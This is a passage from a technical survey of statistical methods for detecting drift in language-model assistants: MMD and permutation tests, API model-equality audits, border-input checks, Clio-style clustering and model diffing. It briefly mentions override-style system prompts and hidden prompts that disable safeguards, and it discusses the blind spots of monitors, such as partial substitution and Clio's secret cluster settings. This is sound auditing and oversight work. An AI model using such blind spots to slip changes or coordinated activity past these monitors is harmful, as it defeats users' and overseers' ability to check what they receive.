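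These limits are probably sharper than they would be in practice. A test at the 5% level should reject in about 5% of comparisons even when nothing differs, but at a difference of 1%, the rejection rate was zero for every feature. This is probably because the compared collections shared most of their texts, which removed much of the ordinary sampling noise.

Another experiment is more relevant to monitoring opinions and tone. Dima and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 short book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was neutral. The other two added a sentence telling the model to ignore what followed, then described the model as either the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" LLM ever. Individual reviews looked unremarkable, but the distribution of sentiment scores under each altered prompt differed from the neutral one, with p-values of around 10⁻²⁵.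 On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the sad instruction and to 0.480 with the happy one. The test detected both altered prompts, but because both lowered the average, an analyst could not have reliably inferred the instruction from the direction of the shift.

A test on one feature misses any change that doesn't affect that feature. If an assistant starts recommending the opposite policy in answers of the same length and tone, tests on word count and sentiment will not detect the change. Testing many features helps only if one of them responds to the change, and it adds chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted error rate among the tests, so with ten features and a 5% overall rate, at least one p-value must be below 0.5%. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values pᵢ of k independent tests by computing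 −2 Σ ln pᵢ and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.10 combine to about 0.03. The method requires the features to be independent, but features of the same text rarely are.

Dima and colleagues also tried compressing each text's embedding into a single number so that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could compare texts by meaning. With 11,000 texts, this detected a 10% difference only half the time, because a single number loses too much of what an embedding contains. Testing word count detected the difference every time.

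### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids that compression. It needs only a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives a similarity score for any two texts. If nothing has changed, an old answer should on average be as similar to a new answer as two old answers are to each other, or two new ones. If the assistant has changed, similarity across the samples falls short of similarity within them, and MMD measures the shortfall:

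MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ are two independent answers from P, y and y′ are two independent answers from Q, and E is the average over all such draws.

The formula comes from a distance between averages. A valid kernel always corresponds to some list of features φ, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(a, b) = φ(a) · φ(b). Let μ_P be the average of φ(x) over P, and μ_Q the average of φ(y) over Q. The squared distance between the averages is

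|μ_P − μ_Q|² = μ_P · μ_P + μ_Q · μ_Q − 2 μ_P · μ_Q

Because x and x′ are independent, μ_P · μ_P equals the average of φ(x) · φ(x′), which is E k(x, x′). The other two terms follow the same way. MMD² is therefore never negative, and it is 0 when P = Q.

The simplest useful kernel is 1 when two answers fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the share of category i before and qᵢ its share afterwards. Two old answers match with probability Σpᵢ², two new ones with probability Σqᵢ², and an old and a new one with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. So

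MMD² = Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

If an assistant used to split its recommendations evenly between spring and autumn and now splits them 60/40, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. This equals the sum of the squared changes in the two seasons' shares, 0.1² + 0.1².

With embeddings of length 1 and cosine similarity as the kernel, φ is the embedding itself and MMD² is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. It therefore misses any change that leaves the average the same. In the example from the discussion of convergence, an even split between two ideas became a majority of 80% and an opposed minority of 20% while the average stayed at (0.6, 0). A kernel that falls off with distance can detect such changes. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, here k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²). In the example, it gives an average similarity of 0.54 between two earlier answers, 0.69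 between two later answers and 0.37 between an earlier and a later one, so MMD² is 0.54 + 0.69 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.49. The Gaussian kernel belongs to a class for which MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough answers it will detect any change in the distribution of embeddings.

### The permutation test

Whether 0.02 is large depends on how many answers were used to calculate it. Even when P = Q and both split evenly between two categories, the shares in two samples of 100 differ by chance, and the formula gives 0.01 on average. A permutation test uses the data to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. Suppose an analyst has 100 old answers split 50/50 and 100 new ones split 60/40.

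1. Compute MMD² for the two samples as they stand. Here it is 0.02.
2. Put all 200 answers in one pile and forget which sample each came from.
3. Shuffle the pile, deal it into two groups of 100, and compute MMD² for these groups.
4. Repeat the shuffling and dealing many times, say 1,000. The results show how MMD² behaves when the labels "old" and "new" mean nothing.
5. Take the share of shuffles in which MMD² was at least as large as in step 1. That share is the p-value.

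In this example, about 20% of the shuffles produce an MMD² of 0.02 or more, so the data give little reason to think the assistant has changed. With 1,000 answers in each sample and the same two splits, the proportion would be about 1 in 100,000. (A thousand shuffles would show only that it was below roughly 1 in 1,000.) The distance, which estimates the size of the change, is 0.02 in both cases. The p-value differs because it is the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

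The right way to shuffle depends on how the data were collected. On a probe panel, the analyst should shuffle answers only within each question, so that both groups keep the same questions. In production logs, one user's answers are not independent, so it is safer to keep each user's answers together and shuffle users than to shuffle single answers.

### Model Equality Testing

Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed the MMD test as a general way to compare two samples. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied it to language models sold through an API. Several companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, for example, and a customer cannot see whether a company has altered the model. The company may have quantized it (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), fine-tuned it (trained it further), or added a watermark (a statistical pattern that makes its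 text recognisable later).

Gao and colleagues compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so their MMD is an average over prompts. They tried several kernels. An exact-match kernel is little use for long answers because two samples of paragraphs may contain no duplicates. Their preferred Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is a token, "go to Lisbon in spring" and "go to Lisbon in autumn" agree in four of five positions. The score measures only wording, and it depends on alignment. Adding one word to the front of either sentence would shift every later word by one position and reduce the score to 0.

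The main experiments used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article in up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two versions being compared, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. Power varied widely even for 8-bit quantization alone, from 100% for the two largest Llama models to 30% for Mistral 7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 8% is barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

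Fine-tuning was easier to detect. A single pass through 1,000 training examples, with a small learning rate, already gave a power above 50%, even when the researchers had trained the model on computer code and tested it on encyclopedia text. Training for one purpose had changed answers on an unrelated subject, so a panel can detect an update aimed at a subject it does not cover. For the same reason, a rejection on political questions may result from an update that had nothing to do with politics.

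In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed both from those of Meta's full-precision weights and from those of the common 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 failed. Auditing the most expensive endpoint on any one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large, such as that of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, whose answers were about as far from those of Meta's weights (a distance of 0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Liang, a co-author of the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, but according to the paper the company did not see the results before publication. A pass may mean that the quantization was harmless or that the test lacked the power to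 detect it.

### How much the test misses

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an audit by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), found the same method less effective. On smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. On larger models, the test worked when every answer came from the quantized version, but its power fell to about 5% when the researchers substituted only 20% of the answers.

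The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. A test can have high median power across several kinds of alteration and negligible power against one of them, and *Model Equality Testing* already included such cases in its results for individual models. Partial substitution is also harder to detect, which follows from the formula for MMD. If a share δ of the answers comes from Q and the rest from P, the distance between the averages shrinks to δ times its full value, and MMD² shrinks to δ² times its full value. At 20% substitution, MMD² is only 4% of its full value, so keeping the same power takes about 25 times as many answers.

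Partial changes are common outside adversarial settings, because providers often release updates to a fraction of users first and some faults affect only certain servers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers to up to 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model and went undetected for weeks. By the same arithmetic, a two-sample test would have needed about 39 times as many answers to detect this fault as to detect one that affected every request.

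Cai and colleagues also point out the opposite problem, that MMD can be quite large between copies of the same model, even when a reputable company runs one of them. They conclude that the test cannot be fully trusted. In their trial with 100 prompts and randomness turned off, the answers from various API services never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in software and hardware. A rejection for this reason would lead an auditor to wrongly accuse a company of swapping the model. The same rejection is correct for someone monitoring what users receive, because the output distributions do differ, though they must still decide whether the difference is big enough to matter.

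### Rank-based uniformity test

MMD needs repeated answers to the same prompts, which makes an audit easy for a provider to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that sends each prompt to the API only once. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the original model to generate many answers to each prompt (100 in the experiments).

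The copy then scores every answer, including the API's, by how unexpected its tokens are. At each step the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank statistic is r = 0.37, with ties broken at random. When the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs a different model that often produces tokens to which the original gives low probability, r will shift towards 1.

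The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. With n prompts and the values sorted from r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are n evenly spaced points, so ω² is small when the values of r lie close to them.

Zhu and colleagues gave each test 100 API calls. Their method used one call for each of 100 prompts, while the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test used ten calls for each of 10 prompts. They measured each test's statistical power as the share of substituted answers rose from 0 to 100%, then averaged it over that range. For 4-bit quantization, the new test's average power was 0.39 on Google's Gemma 2 9B, against 0.21 for MMD; 0.59 against 0.50 on Mistral 7B; and 0.64 against 0.63 on Llama 3.2 3B. For 8-bit quantization of Gemma and Mistral, no method detected the change appreciably more often than its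 false-alarm rate. Hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the new test and 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD.

On one commercial service, MMD rejected every time, while the rank test seldom did. The service left out the space that normally precedes an answer's first word, which shifted every later character by one position and broke the alignment that MMD's Hamming kernel depends on. Restoring the space cut MMD's rejection rate from 100% to 21%.

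Because the test needs a trusted copy of the model, outsiders can use it only on models with published weights, which excludes most of the assistants with the largest audiences. A provider has the weights of its own earlier versions, and the method suits its data because real users mostly ask a question once and the rank test needs only one new answer per question. The provider could sample current conversations, have the old version answer each prompt 100 times, and see where the new answer ranks among the old ones. Because each answer is compared only with old answers to the same question, a change in the mix of questions would not cause a false alarm. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The test would miss a change that did not affect the score, such as a swap between two opinions that the old version was equally likely to give.

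### Prompts on the border

All these tests need a fair number of answers per run, which makes hourly checks of many services expensive. Log probabilities can reduce the cost. Some APIs return them for the most likely tokens, and they contain far more information than one sampled word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to look for changes with one prompt and one output token, since fine-tuning or quantization typically alters all of a model's weights. But many services do not provide them. A March 2025 survey of APIs by Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic for none.

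Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got similar sensitivity from text alone by finding "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature 0, rounding differences decide which of the two the model outputs, so the same prompt can give either one. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

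The auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each to form the reference. Each later check sends every prompt three more times and compares the token frequencies with the reference. If two first tokens are still equally likely for a prompt, its three answers will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000, so unanimous answers on every prompt are strong evidence of a change.

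On nine small models that the researchers had fine-tuned, pruned or disturbed with noise, the method reached an accuracy of 0.90, measured as the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. Hourly checks at this accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A temperature-0 variant of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method's accuracy was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

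Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which an entirely different model replaced a Mistral model. The evidence for the other seven is circumstantial at most, so the trial does not establish the method's false-alarm rate on live services.

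The answers needed for one check differ greatly between the methods:

| Test | Access needed | Answers per check in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on text features (Dima and colleagues) | Text | 3,000 to 22,000 per sample |
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Text, and repeated answers to each prompt | About 250 per sample |
| Rank-based uniformity (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, and a trusted copy of the model | 100 from the API and 10,000 from the copy |
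| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | First token, at or near temperature 0 | 15, after 250 for the reference |

The studies looked for different changes, so the table does not rank the tests by quality. The border-input test is the cheapest to run but also the least informative. A tie between two first tokens after a meaningless prompt has nothing to do with the assistant's opinions, and a harmless change of hardware might break it. Someone who wants to know whether answers have shifted in meaning could run the border-input test regularly and a full panel of real questions only when that test detects a change.

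### Interpreting a rejection

A rejection is evidence that the two samples came from different distributions, subject to the chosen risk of error. It applies only to the questions asked and the settings used. The test does not identify the cause, which in the cases above could be a new system prompt, a replaced model or even a missing space.

A statistically significant result does not show that the change matters, because with a large enough sample a test will reject for a difference that no user could notice. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). In several pairs the answers differed greatly while accuracy was nearly equal, often because both services failed but in different ways. An analyst should therefore report an estimate of the size of the change along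 with the p-value. The category kernel is helpful here because its result can be converted into shares. When answers shift between two options, an MMD² of 0.02 means that ten percentage points moved from one to the other.

The choice of kernel determines what counts as a change. The Hamming kernel responds to new wording even if the advice is the same, yet it would barely register a reversal from "support" to "oppose" in an otherwise identical paragraph, because only one word differs. Embeddings tolerate rewording better, but they too can place opposite opinions close together. The most direct kernel for semantic drift compares the position or recommendation each answer expresses, but the categories must be defined beforehand, and it will miss any change within a category. None of these studies tested whether MMD can detect a shift of opinion in a widely used assistant, and their power figures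 come mostly from quantized or fine-tuned models, so they do not carry over to that case.

A test that fails to reject the hypothesis of no change gives weaker evidence than one that rejects it. There may have been no change, the change may have affected too few answers, or the statistic may have been insensitive to it. To narrow this down, an analyst can introduce a known change, for example by replacing 5% of the new answers with answers from another model, and count how often the test detects it. Running this trial before reporting that nothing changed shows how large a change the test could have detected. The trial has to follow the same schedule as the real monitoring, because repeating a test every day increases the chance of a false alarm. If the test does reject, analysts still have to find out which answers changed, which for millions of conversations means grouping them by meaning.

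## Semantic clustering of large numbers of conversations

A two-sample test can show that an assistant's answers have changed, but not how. Clustering helps describe the change. It sorts texts into groups of similar meaning and counts the texts in each, so an analyst can report, for example, that advice to see a career counsellor has risen from 10% to 16% of the answers about unhappiness at work. Most published studies cluster what users ask, but the same method can be applied to the assistant's replies.

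### How Clio works

Anthropic uses a five-step system called Clio to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A program can compute simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences and without personal details.
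2. **Embed the answers.** Another model turns each of these short summaries into an embedding of 768 numbers. Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation, so the question asked in step 1 determines which conversations end up close together.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k points, called centroids, and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its texts and repeats the process until the groups settle.
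4. **Name the clusters.** A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. **Build a hierarchy.** A large dataset can produce thousands of clusters. The model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this for each level, so 1,000 clusters might become 100 categories and then 10.

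One user in the WildChat collection asked for a caption for a short video on why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", two levels below a category for digital marketing. As one of several privacy measures, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, so its ordinary reports omit changes confined to a handful of users.

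Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 in language model calls. $45.00 of that pays for the model that reads the conversations in step 1, so a separate pass for a second facet would nearly double the bill. At the same rate, a million conversations would cost about $490, which makes regular monitoring of a large sample affordable.

### How accurate the clusters are

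For the main test of accuracy, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. In both tests Clio formed its own small clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues supplied the broad categories to sort them into. The 94% result therefore shows that summarising and clustering preserve a conversation's subject, but not that Clio would find the same 20 categories unaided. When Clio formed the categories itself, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

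Reviewers also checked results from real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Long conversations on several topics caused the most trouble because the summaries sometimes left out part of what the user asked for.

Errors like these distort a comparison over time only slightly if they stay the same. Suppose 6% of texts go to a wrong category, spread evenly over the other 19. A true rise of 10 percentage points in one category would appear as a rise of 9.4 points. Updating the model that writes the summaries is a bigger problem, because the new version will make different errors, which could look like a change in the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep updating Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its privacy safeguards. An analyst who compares two periods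 should therefore process both with the same version.

### Clustering replies instead of requests

The main results in *Clio* concern requests. In a sample of a million conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Such shares estimate P_t(x) in the formula from the first section, and a change in them is a mix effect. To study the answers, an analyst has to ask about the assistant's messages in step 1 instead.

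Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this for the values Claude expresses, meaning the considerations about what is good or important that guide a response. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement and not only facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values shown in the assistant's messages, in one to four words each. In one public example, a user wanted proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The assistant described both sides of the debate and recommended asking a scholar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values in that response as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise.

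Huang and colleagues found 3,307 different values, which they grouped into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, epistemic values (concerned with knowledge) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%. The most common individual values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

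Human reviewers approved the labels for 98.8% of 80 conversations. However, they were judging labels the model had already written, which is an easier test than matching labels people had chosen independently. The labels also don't always describe the assistant's own leanings. For example, the model may record "religious devotion" when a user asks for a prayer. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude, which was labelling Claude's answers, may be predisposed to find helpfulness in them.

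A facet about the reply does not remove the mix effect. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when giving relationship advice, so that value would become more common if more people asked about relationships. A comparison of three models in the study's appendix shows how much this can matter. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted the user's values in 9.5% of conversations, against 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different tasks, and Huang and colleagues also compared the models on two tasks separately:

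| Strong resistance to the user's values | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus resisted least on both tasks, so its high total must come from other tasks or a different mix of tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus expresses values more strongly even on similar tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Opus gave strong support more often than the other models in creative writing (58.7%, against 40.2% and 37.2%) but less often in software development.

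Another weakness of the comparison is that Huang and colleagues clustered the tasks separately for each model, so they had to match the clusters by name. For instance, they paired "Creative fiction writing and narrative development across genres" with "Assist with creative writing and storytelling across diverse fictional genres". Clusters matched this way may not cover the same kinds of conversation.

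### Comparing two periods

A comparison over time avoids this matching problem if both periods use the same clusters. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that the company Fiddler AI built into its monitoring software. The analyst runs k-means once, on texts from a reference period, and keeps the centroids fixed. The analyst then assigns each later text to its nearest centroid and compares each cluster's share of texts between the two periods.

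Suppose that in March and again in June, an outsider asks an assistant the same set of questions about unhappiness at work and collects 10,000 answers each time.

| Main advice in the answer | March | June | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and talk to your manager | 40% | 34% | −6 | −8.8 |
| Find another job, then leave | 35% | 36% | +1 | +1.5 |
| Leave now | 15% | 14% | −1 | −2.0 |
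| See a career counsellor | 10% | 16% | +6 | +12.6 |

The last column shows each change divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two samples this large. Huang and colleagues used the same statistic, called an adjusted residual, to find which values are associated with which tasks. If the answers are independent of one another, the shift from talking to a manager to seeing a counsellor is far too large to be chance. The fall in "Leave now" would just pass a single test at the 5% level, which requires 1.96 standard errors, but it fails after a Bonferroni correction for four clusters, which raises the threshold to 2.50.

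Gupta and colleagues summarise such a table in one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With pᵢ and qᵢ as the two shares of cluster i and mᵢ as their average,

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The measure is 0 when each cluster has the same share in both periods and 1 when the periods have no cluster in common. Here it is 0.007, and the counsellor row contributes 72% of that. The row for talking to a manager also moved by six points but contributes much less, because a change in a rare answer raises the measure more than an equal change in a common one. A single number is convenient for a daily chart, but readers need the table to see which answers changed.

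With production traffic, the analyst should make a separate table for each kind of question and combine the tables with fixed weights. Otherwise, a change in the mix of questions will look like a change in the answers. Clustering short summaries of the advice also helps, because embeddings of the full answers could easily put "stay" and "leave" in the same cluster. Summaries may not prevent this entirely, so the analyst should read some texts from each cluster to check.

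### What can go wrong

**Refitting the clusters.** Running k-means afresh on each month's data makes the months hard to compare, although it keeps the clusters suited to the current texts. The algorithm usually starts from random centroids, and Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuous range and not well-separated groups, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary and will move from run to run. In the example, a new run in June might split the advice to see a counsellor into one cluster about counsellors, with 9% of the answers, and another about therapists, with 7%. An analyst who matched the clusters by name would compare 9% with March's 10% and miss the rise to 16%. A split can also make a cluster appear to shrink when no answer has changed.

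If there are too few clusters, a change can happen entirely inside one of them. For example, if "Leave now" and "Find another job, then leave" were in the same cluster, a large shift from one answer to the other would not change any cluster's share of the conversations. If there are too many clusters, each holds too few conversations to measure changes well. Clio's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. A count of that size varies by about 10 by chance, so it would have to change by roughly 28% between two periods to be distinguishable from chance. Having more clusters also makes a false alarm more likely.

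Gupta and colleagues suggest using as many clusters as possible while keeping enough texts in each. On three datasets, they found that using more than 6 to 10 clusters did little to improve sensitivity. That range probably doesn't apply to subtle changes in an assistant's answers, because two of the datasets had artificial shifts between broad categories, such as more science and less religion in a set of newsgroup posts. Anthropic varies Clio's number of clusters with the size of the dataset and keeps the values secret, since they would help someone learn how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. Two runs on samples of different sizes may therefore group the same conversations into broader or narrower clusters.

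Fixed centroids have no place for an answer that did not exist in the reference period. If the assistant starts to recommend unpaid leave, each such answer is still assigned to the nearest centroid, perhaps "Leave now", and the table wrongly shows more people being told to resign. To detect this, an analyst can find the distance that only 1% of reference texts exceed from their assigned centroids. If 5% of the new texts lie farther away than that, some of them probably express something new. The analyst can cluster these texts separately, add the new centroids to the old ones, and reassign the texts from both periods so that the shares remain comparable. This check misses a new idea that lies close to an old centroid, so it also helps to have a model rename the clusters from recent texts and see whether the old names still fit.

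### Describing a difference in words

Some changes leave every cluster's share the same. If an assistant becomes more hesitant on all subjects, or starts to mention goblins in its metaphors, its answers may fall into the same clusters as before. Other methods therefore have a language model read samples from both sets of texts and state the difference directly. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), older techniques such as counting word sequences typically produce lists of words that still need interpreting, whereas newer ones produce sentences. The paper's method also lets researchers specify other variables to account for. In monitoring, the kind of question would be an obvious choice, since accounting for it could keep the descriptions from merely reporting that users had changed the subject.

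*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads the answers in batches of five prompts and proposes scales on which the models differ, such as from formal to friendly. Two other models then judge which answer in each pair from a separate validation set ranks higher on the scale. They judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. *VibeCheck* drops a scale if the judges hardly agree on it (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) or if it barely separates the models. It then looks for further scales in the pairs whose answers it still cannot tell apart.

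In one test, Dunlap and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama's answers were more humorous, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. With ten such scales, a simple classifier could tell which model had written which answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a list of scales drawn up in advance. But they acknowledge that the judges are often wrong and that running the system again can give different scales. An analyst who ran it every month could not treat a new scale as evidence that the answers had changed.

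The separate validation set matters because a model asked to find a difference will almost always find one. Suppose the assistant's answers haven't changed, and a model compares 20 old answers with 20 new ones on 100 unrelated traits, each present in half of all answers. On average, about four of the traits will differ by at least seven answers, for example by appearing in 14 old answers and 7 new ones. Each of these differences would seem convincing when described but would disappear in the next sample.

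*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter tests. It criticises VibeCheck for weak statistical validation and for not controlling the context of the prompts. The second criticism is only partly fair, because VibeCheck compares answers to the same prompt, although it does not group the prompts by subject. Pope and colleagues group them first. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one description of how the two versions of the language model differ. Another model then scores answers to prompts not used to write the description, without being told which version produced them. A description is kept only if the scores separate the versions by more than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false descriptions among those kept to 5%.

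To check the method, they gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt each of 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one group of prompts on an unrelated subject produced a description that matched the persona. On average, only 65% of those groups did, though nearly all produced a description that passed the test, so a description can be true and still miss the main change. Real changes were harder to characterise. With persona prompts, the changed version's answer scored higher against the validated descriptions 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On one set of prompts, this fell to 74% for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, and to 63% for a model edited to change particular facts.

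*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports two numbers for each description, both measured on fresh pairs of answers. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the described trait appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the trait identifies the right model. A new verbal tic might have a frequency of 1% and an accuracy of 95%, while a slightly warmer tone might have a frequency of 80% and an accuracy of 55%. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler rule, in which a model counts the texts with the trait in each set and a difference is valid if it exceeds one percentage point. Without a minimum sample size, this rule is too lenient. If 20% of all texts had a trait, its frequency in two random samples of 1,000 texts would differ by more than one percentage point over half the time.

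Setting data aside once is not enough for continuous monitoring, because the analyst keeps forming new ideas about what has changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by testing each description on texts that arrive later. At each step, a model proposes a description using only earlier texts, and the monitor bets that the next text will fit it better than a stored set of texts from before any change. If nothing has changed, no way of choosing descriptions can win on average, so large winnings are evidence of a shift. On three real datasets, including notes from an AI system that documents medical visits, monitors that revised their bets in this way detected shifts sooner than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. The guarantee is approximate because the stored set is finite, and it assumes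 that the texts are independent, which is not true when one user sends several messages or many users copy the same prompt.

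## Correlation between different users' outputs

Cross-user correlation is the tendency of different users' outputs to vary together more than chance and similar questions would explain. Answers can be similar every day without varying together. For example, if an assistant recommends visiting Lisbon in spring to 70% of users every day and in one other season to the rest, two users get the same recommendation 58% of the time. But the correlation is zero if each answer is a separate draw from those probabilities, because knowing that one user got "spring" makes it no more likely that another did.

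Suppose instead that the probability of spring is 60% on half the days and 80% on the other half. The average is still 70%, and two users who ask on the same day get the same recommendation 60% of the time, barely more than before. But one user's answer now gives some information about which kind of day it is, and therefore about everyone else's answers. The correlation between two users is about 0.05. With 100,000 users, the share who get "spring" would differ by 20 percentage points between the two kinds of day, whereas random draws alone would rarely move it by more than 0.3 points.

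### A weak influence on many users

Suppose n users each get one answer a day, and each answer contains a certain phrase with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if user i's answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Xᵢ is p(1−p), and if the correlation between any two users is ρ, their covariance is ρp(1−p). The daily rate is the average of all the Xᵢ, so its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

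Var(rate) = [n p(1−p) + n(n−1) ρ p(1−p)] / n² = p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

If the users are independent, ρ is 0 and the last bracket is 1. With 100,000 users, p = 1% and ρ = 0.0001, the bracket is 1 + 99,999 × 0.0001, or about 11. The phrase still appears in 1,000 answers on an average day, but the daily count typically varies by about 104 answers, instead of 31 if the users were independent.

Nobody could detect such a weak correlation by comparing individual users, because when one user's answer contains the phrase, the probability that another's does rises only from 1% to 1.01%. The effect is visible in the total because 100,000 users form five billion pairs. A correlation of this size arises if the probability of the phrase typically moves by a tenth of a percentage point from day to day. Adding users averages out the randomness in individual answers but not this shared movement. For estimating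 the long-run rate, one day's answers from these 100,000 users are about as informative as answers from 9,100 independent users, and adding users could never raise that figure above 10,000. An alert threshold that assumes independence will therefore be too tight.

An analyst can also use the formula to estimate ρ from the observed daily rates. If their variance is F times what it would be if users' outputs were independent, ρ is about (F − 1)/(n − 1). Over 30 days, F exceeds 1.5 by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100,000 users, a ρ of 0.00001 would double the variance, so a month of data would usually reveal it.

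A small group of linked accounts can produce the same excess variance. Suppose 99,000 users are independent, but the other 1,000 accounts always act together. On one random day in a hundred, all 1,000 produce the phrase, and on other days none do. Averaged over all pairs of accounts, ρ is again 0.0001, and the variance is again 11 times the independent value. However, a weak influence on everyone gives daily counts that mostly fall between 800 and 1,200, whereas the linked accounts leave the count near 990 on ordinary days and raise it to about 1,990 on the days they act. An analyst should therefore look at individual days and accounts as well as the variance.

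### Changes, events and operators

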